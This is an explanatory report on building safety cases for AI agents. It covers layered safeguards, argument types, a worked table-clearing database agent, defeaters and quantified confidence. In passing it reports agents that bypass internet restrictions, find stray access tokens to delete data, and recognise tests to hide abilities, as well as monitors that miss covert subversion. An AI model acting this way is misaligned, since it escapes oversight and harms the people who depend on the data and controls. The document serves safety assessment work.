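A company will usually combine several of these measures, but multiplying their success rates can give a wrong estimate of overall reliability, as Bensalem and colleagues explain. The three layers of their system check that a plan follows the user's instructions and rules, that conditions are within the range the system was approved for, and that each action is carried out safely. Each layer guards against a different kind of failure, so all three have to work.

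Suppose the layers work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, figures that the paper uses only as an illustration. If they fail independently, all three work 78.7% of the time. If nobody knows how their failures are related, the guaranteed minimum comes from adding up the failure rates:

1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 0.77

In the worst case, no two layers fail on the same request, so each failure affects a different request. In the best case, their failures overlap as much as possible, and all three layers work at once on 90% of requests.

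The danger is greater when any one of the layers could prevent the harm on its own. If their failures are independent, all three would fail together in 0.04% of cases. If the dependence between them is unknown, they could fail together in up to 5% of cases, 125 times as often. One misleading instruction could fool every layer that uses the same language model. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different language models or basing one layer on a separate model of the physical system, though different language models share much of their training data.

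Measuring how often layers fail together can narrow the range, but one of the paper's formulas can give too high an answer if all three layers sometimes fail at once. It adds the joint failure rates of all three pairs to the minimum. If each layer fails 5% of the time, and they always fail together, the formula gives a 100% chance that all three work, when the true figure is 95%.

The layers' success rates can be multiplied if each rate is measured only on cases where the earlier layers worked. If the first layer works in 95% of cases, the second works in 94% of those, and the third works in 97% of the cases where both worked, then all three work in 86.6% of cases. To get these figures, the company has to record the layers' results together, and it has to collect them again whenever the model changes.

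## Which reliability claims can a safety case rest on?

Before the table-clearing agent starts work, somebody at the company has to decide whether it is safe enough. Test results, permissions and a shield's proof each support a different claim under different assumptions, so none of them is enough to settle this on its own. A safety case lays out how they fit together so that a reader can look for the weakest step.

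### How a safety case is built

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how recent safety cases for AI combine the claims, arguments and evidence introduced in the opening section. A broad claim usually splits into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly.

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written such cases. Two papers from 2024 helped bring them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues argue that developers of these models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. They leave out companies that build products on somebody else's model, but the structure works for those companies too. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments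 into four types:

| Argument | Claim | In the table-clearing example |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause the harm even if it tried | The agent could not work out how to reach the live databases |
| Control | The system could cause the harm, but safeguards prevent it | The agent could write a delete command, but the database would refuse it |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause the harm, but it will not | The agent has permission to delete live tables, but reliably leaves them alone |
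| Deference | A trustworthy AI adviser judges the system to be safe | Another AI system has reviewed the agent and approved it |

Inability arguments are often the simplest, but they no longer hold once a model becomes capable of the harm. Lee and colleagues add that AI developers often argue by comparison, claiming that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. If the company's staff used to delete one live table in 2,000 by mistake, an agent that does so once in 4,000 requests would pass. But the old rate may never have been shown to be acceptable.

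The writer of a safety case also has to decide what counts as the system. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that the boundary usually encloses the parts the designer controls. If it is too narrow, nobody deals with some risks, and if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for things nobody on the project can change. At PocketOS, a boundary around the coding agent alone would have left out the cloud provider's delete call. Long doubts that these methods transfer easily to very capable AI systems, because applying them raises unsolved scientific questions about how such systems work.

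### How developers use safety cases now

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes aviation-style rigour hard to achieve. OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

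The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describe the main recommendations:

- Developers should check training data and graders so that training does not reward cheating. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, since this could teach the model to hide its intentions.
- They should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress.
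- They should attack their own sandboxes (isolated test environments) with saved versions of the models in training, to find gaps before a model does.
- A live monitor should catch most misaligned actions, records should be tamper-proof, and a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run should answer for the case in their performance reviews.

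Most of these are procedures, and a procedure supports a claim only when somebody has measured how well it works. A safety case that relies on the monitor would have to state what share of misaligned actions the monitor catches, and of which kinds. That is hard to measure because the actions it misses produce no alert. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, so they do not cover how the finished agent behaves when customers use it.

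In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the full list a good aspiration but doubts that carrying it out would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt at a harmful action as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting attempts would also give assessors more data than counting only completed harm.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company had introduced by November. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. Alignment matters more as the model gains wider access. OpenAI's argument therefore relies less on control and more on the model's trustworthiness as the number of people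 the model could harm increases.

OpenAI has also invited outsiders to check its work. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, independent organisations will be able to assess its safety cases for training, internal use and public release. In November it signed agreements with four assessors, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer:

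1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence supporting them. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says they lack the employee-level access that Altman promised.

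Other developers have made related commitments, which *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* compares. It quotes one plan for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most pressing risks from misaligned models and explains how the developer has reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind planned to have internal councils approve its response when a model reached an alert threshold. These plans are from 2025, and at least Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

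In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute offers to help developers establish best practice, without trying to impose requirements. This best practice could later inform formal standards.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have since gone further, proposing that companies be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without triggering a new safety case. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

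In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects commercial pressure to turn safety cases into a stamp of approval for releases that would have happened anyway. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches before he resigned, thinks current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after deployment. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that one person's error can't cause a catastrophe, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

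Westover's objection is strongest for models that are too capable for inability arguments to apply. Developers of these models have to show that a safeguard or the model itself will work nearly every time, which requires a different kind of evidence.

### Inability and reliability need opposite limits

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an inability argument about cyberattacks. The argument's top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This rests on two narrower claims: that the system would give attackers no significant help with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

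A safety case that argues a model is incapable of an attack cannot rest on a low success rate per attempt alone. If the model succeeds in 2% of attempts, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The argument therefore needs an upper limit on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with k as large as the number of attempts an attacker could make.

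Establishing such a limit takes as much testing as establishing a limit on an agent's failures. To show that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 5%, about 5,840 test attempts would all have to fail. If attempts on the same target tend to succeed or fail together, retrying helps the attacker less, but the attacker can look for an easier target.

To argue that an agent or safeguard will work, a safety case needs a lower bound on its reliability. An agent that handles 98% of requests correctly has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 100 requests. A 2% rate is too high to support most claims of reliability if it is an agent's failure rate, or a claim of inability if it is an attack's success rate.

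The lower limit on reliability has to hold over the whole operating envelope. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests in a test, and the 1% it misses are all the requests in one unusual file format. An attacker who discovers that format will get past the filter every time, even though a user who never tries it rarely will. The 99% average is useful only when nobody is choosing requests to cause a failure.

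A flaw in a test can also make a reliability claim more cautious and an inability claim too optimistic, or the reverse. If the software around a model crashes in a fifth of its runs, the measured success rate will be too low, which has the first effect. Copies of the answers online have the second, because they raise the success rate. Evaluation awareness can weaken both claims, since a model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous ability or behave unusually well.

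Control arguments need both kinds of limit. The company must show that its database reliably rejects delete commands from the agent's account and that the agent cannot obtain another account. It must reassess the second claim whenever the agent becomes more capable, even if the database has not changed.

### Which measure fits which claim?

The measures of reliability differ in what they hold fixed and what they average over, and this determines which claims they can support:

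| Measure | Held fixed | Averaged over | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success | One task and one run | Nothing | The agent can do the task, so a claim of inability is false |
| Mean success | The set of test tasks | Tasks and runs | The number of failures to expect if real requests resemble the tests |
| pass^k | The task and the number of runs | Chance differences between runs, and usually tasks | The agent can repeat the same job without failing |
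| Low regret | The information available | Test cases, or nothing if the limit covers every goal | The agent uses its information well |
| Limit on failure probability per request | The definition of failure, the mix of requests and the version of the agent | Requests as they arise in use | The defined failure is rare enough |
| Worst case over listed conditions | Each condition in turn | Requests within that condition | The limit holds in every listed condition |
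| Guarantee under a model | The rules of the model | Nothing, or the model's own probabilities | The agent cannot cause the specified harm, or rarely does, if the model is right |
| Bounded severity | The most damage that one failure can do | Nothing | No single failure does more damage than stated |

A limit on failure probability is usually the best starting point for a claim about rare harm, because it refers to a defined failure and to real requests. Mean success is almost as useful if success means avoiding that failure, but it usually counts serious and trivial failures together. A high pass^k on one table is weak evidence about other tables. Low regret doesn't show that failure is rare, because even the best possible policy with one status check makes the wrong decision on 5% of tables.

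An agent can meet a limit on its average error rate and still exceed that limit on one database. Suppose the agent deletes a table only after two independent "abandoned" readings. It then deletes a live table in 0.025% of requests on a database where 10% of tables are live, 0.075% where 30% are, and 0.125% where half are. With equal numbers of requests from the three databases, the average is 0.075%, which is within a limit of one in 1,000 (0.1%), but the rate on the third database is above it. A safety case that covers all three therefore has to use the worst figure, and even that figure may not hold for a fourth database.

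Bounded severity is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to predict the agent's behaviour, but small losses add up. Suppose the agent can only archive tables, and each live table it archives by mistake costs $200 in interruptions. At 1,000 requests a day over 250 working days, an error rate of 0.025% causes about 62 interruptions a year and costs $12,500, more than the $10,000 cost of losing a live table. A safety case that limits severity therefore also needs to limit frequency, although the frequency limit may be looser than it would be if severity were unbounded.

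### A safety case for the table-clearing agent

The company wants to claim that fewer than one request in 10,000 leads to the permanent loss of a live table. This is false for an agent that deletes a table after two "abandoned" readings, because that agent loses a live table once in 4,000 requests even if the two checks are independent. No amount of testing can establish the claim, so the company has to change the system before it can write the safety case.

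It therefore removes the agent's permission to delete. The agent archives a table when both checks return "abandoned" and otherwise leaves it alone. A separate program, which is a simple shield, deletes an archived table after 13 months, but only if the log shows that nobody tried to use it. The agent still archives about 812 of every 900 abandoned tables.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
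| Top claim | Fewer than one request in 10,000 leads to the permanent loss of a live table |
| Envelope | The customer and sales databases, where at most 10% of tables are live, and requests that each name one table |
| What the agent cannot observe | Whether anybody still needs the table, and whether both checks have missed the same use |
| Permissions | The database refuses delete commands from the agent's account, and the agent has no other way to reach the data |
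| Test evidence | The agent handled 299 live test tables without archiving any, and staff restored 59 archived tables without a failure |
| Shield assumptions | Somebody tries to use nearly every live table at least once in 13 months, and the log records every attempt |

The 299 tests support a limit of 1% on the share of live tables that the agent archives, which is one in 1,000 requests. To meet the top claim, the archive has to save at least 90% of those tables, so it can lose at most 10%. The 59 restorations support a limit of 5% on failed restorations, which leaves 5% for live tables that nobody tries to use within 13 months.

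This last allowance is the weakest part of the case. The status check is most likely to miss live tables that people seldom use, so the tables that the agent archives by mistake are not typical live tables. The company could look through old logs for live tables that the check missed and see whether anyone used them within 13 months. It would need 59 such tables, all used within that time. Since a single check misses one live table in 20, the company would have to examine about 1,180 live tables to find 59 that were missed, and it may not have that many.

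### Looking for defeaters

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a "defensible" argument, and the best way to find out whether it is defensible is to have somebody attack it. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving this job to people inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws. Each specific reason for doubt is a defeater:

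| Defeater | Part it threatens | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds another access token, as at PocketOS | Permissions | Search everything the agent can read for tokens, and try to delete a table from its account |
| The agent was more careful because it recognised the test tables | Tests | Let the agent propose archiving real tables while a person carries it out, and compare the error rates |
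| The test tables see more use than the company's own | Tests | Include tables that people use once a year |
| Nobody opens a live table for 13 months, for example because it holds records for a tax inspection | Shield assumptions | Ask every department which records it must keep, and block their deletion |
| The log misses access through a backup copy | Shield assumptions | Read test tables by every known route and check the log |
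| A restored table opens but lacks its newest records | Restoration tests | Compare each restored table with the original |

Engineers often search for such problems with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). For each part of the system, they ask how it can fail, what would cause the failure, how anyone would notice and what would limit the damage. Pan, Hong and Xie extend this analysis beyond the model to how the agent checks and stops, its conduct, and the organisation around it. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it. No single part seems to have failed, so an analysis that treats the parts separately could miss the problem.

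The company also has to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues suggest weighing how much a defeater would reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be true and how much work it would take to resolve. The access token should come first here, because it would bypass the whole archive and searching for it takes little work. Checking the department lists takes longer, but the defeater involving the tax records is too plausible to ignore.

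No list of defeaters will be complete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a long-running model saw failures that its pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited use. For the table-clearing agent, a trial with reversible archiving could reveal unlisted defeaters with little harm, but not those that take more than a year to appear.

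### When the evidence expires

Since evidence holds only for the version tested, Pan, Hong and Xie advise documenting every change and retesting whatever it affects. Because each piece of evidence in the database case supports a separate claim, the company can see what it has to repeat:

| Event | Evidence that no longer counts | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New model or prompt | The 299 tests on live tables | Restoration tests and records of how people use tables |
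| New tool or permission | The search for other ways to reach the data, and the 299 tests | Restoration tests |
| New database or data source | The share of live tables, the 299 tests and the 13-month assumption | Restoration tests, if the archive system is the same |
| New archive or logging software | Restoration tests and checks of the log | The 299 tests, if the agent's own tools are unchanged |
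| Permanent loss of a live table | The top claim, until the company knows the cause | Whatever the investigation confirms |

A new model also weakens the evidence about permissions. The database will still reject the agent's delete commands, but a more capable agent may find a token that its predecessor overlooked. If the company could no longer rely on the 299 tests and assumed that the new agent archived every live table, it would have to be able to restore all but one in 1,000 of those tables. Supporting that claim would take 2,995 restoration tests without a failure, instead of 59.

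The company using the model may not know that it has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which the provider can update without notice. The company using the model can ask for a fixed version, or rerun a few test tables every day to look for changes, although a small sample would reveal only large ones.

Reviews at fixed intervals are a useful backup. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports for its most capable models need updating. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk. If an agent's provider updates the model every 90 days, a six-monthly review alone could leave an outdated safety case in force for most of those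 six months.

### Should a safety case state its confidence as a number?

Even a well-built safety case might be wrong, so whoever approves it will want to know how far to trust it. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and such forecasts have been right 95% of the time. That 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is. Similarly, a safety case can claim a failure rate below one in 10,000, and its author can be 95% confident in that claim.

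The remaining 5% can matter more than the claimed rate. Suppose that if the case is wrong, the agent loses a live table once in 200 requests, as the agent with a single check does. The overall probability of losing a live table on a request could then be

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.000345

or about one in 2,900, more than three times the claimed limit. Most of that comes from the chance that the case is wrong. A tighter limit would hardly help, and the company would do better to reduce its doubts about the argument.

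Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify such confidence for part of the cyber-misuse case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for building and challenging safety cases. The method first requires the argument to be logically valid, so that the top claim must be true if all its parts are. They then examined how to estimate the probability of each part. They combined the estimates in the two ways already shown for layered safeguards, by multiplying the probabilities, which assumes independence, or by subtracting the "sum of doubts" from one, which does not.

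With seven parts, both methods require about 99.3% confidence in every part to reach 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues think that level would be very hard to achieve, particularly for parts that depend on judgements about the future. A full safety case has many more parts, and with 50, each would need about 99.9% confidence.

The database case has five parts that must all hold: the permissions, the archiving rate, the restorations, the 13-month assumption and the log. If the company has 95% confidence in each, multiplying the five gives 77% overall, and adding up the doubts gives 75%. To reach 95% overall, it needs about 99% in each part. More tests can achieve this for the archiving rate (459 instead of 299) and the restorations (90 instead of 59). Strictly, a test's confidence level is not the probability that a claim is true, so the company would also need a prior. The claim that the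 agent has no other way to reach the data is harder to support, because there is no similar number of tests that would raise confidence in it from 95% to 99%.

The estimates for such parts must come from judgement. One established approach is the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with language models, so that outsiders can repeat the process and read the reasoning behind each number. This doesn't necessarily make the estimates more accurate, since models that agree may be making the same mistake.

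Supporters of quantifying doubt can still argue that numbers help a developer see which doubts matter most, compare two versions of an argument and decide when further work is no longer worthwhile. A bare statement that a system is safe enough provides none of this information. Numbers also show how quickly modest doubts add up, which a reader could easily miss in a long case where every part sounds convincing.

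One argument for qualitative judgement is that a precise figure may still be a guess. Engineers in older industries often avoid the problem by following a standard that sets how much work each level of risk requires, such as ISO 26262 for car electronics or DO-178C for aircraft software. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves how much evidence is enough.

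The 99.3% requirement also applies only to arguments in which every part has to be true. When two separate arguments support the same claim and the company has 90% confidence in each, the chance that both are wrong is 1% if they are independent and up to 10% if they are not. For the database agent, a second argument might be that a daily backup outside the company keeps every table for ten years. This argument would be fairly independent of the one about the archive, as long as the agent could not reach the backup too.

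Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are very difficult to produce, but that trying to produce them improves the safety case. As the risks grow, they recommend methods like Assurance 2.0, along with outside critics and diagrams for executives with little technical background. An executive who sees only "75%" would not learn that most of the tests went well and that the main worry is a few tables that nobody opens for 13 months. The company can act on that worry, so the executive needs to see it as well as the 75%.
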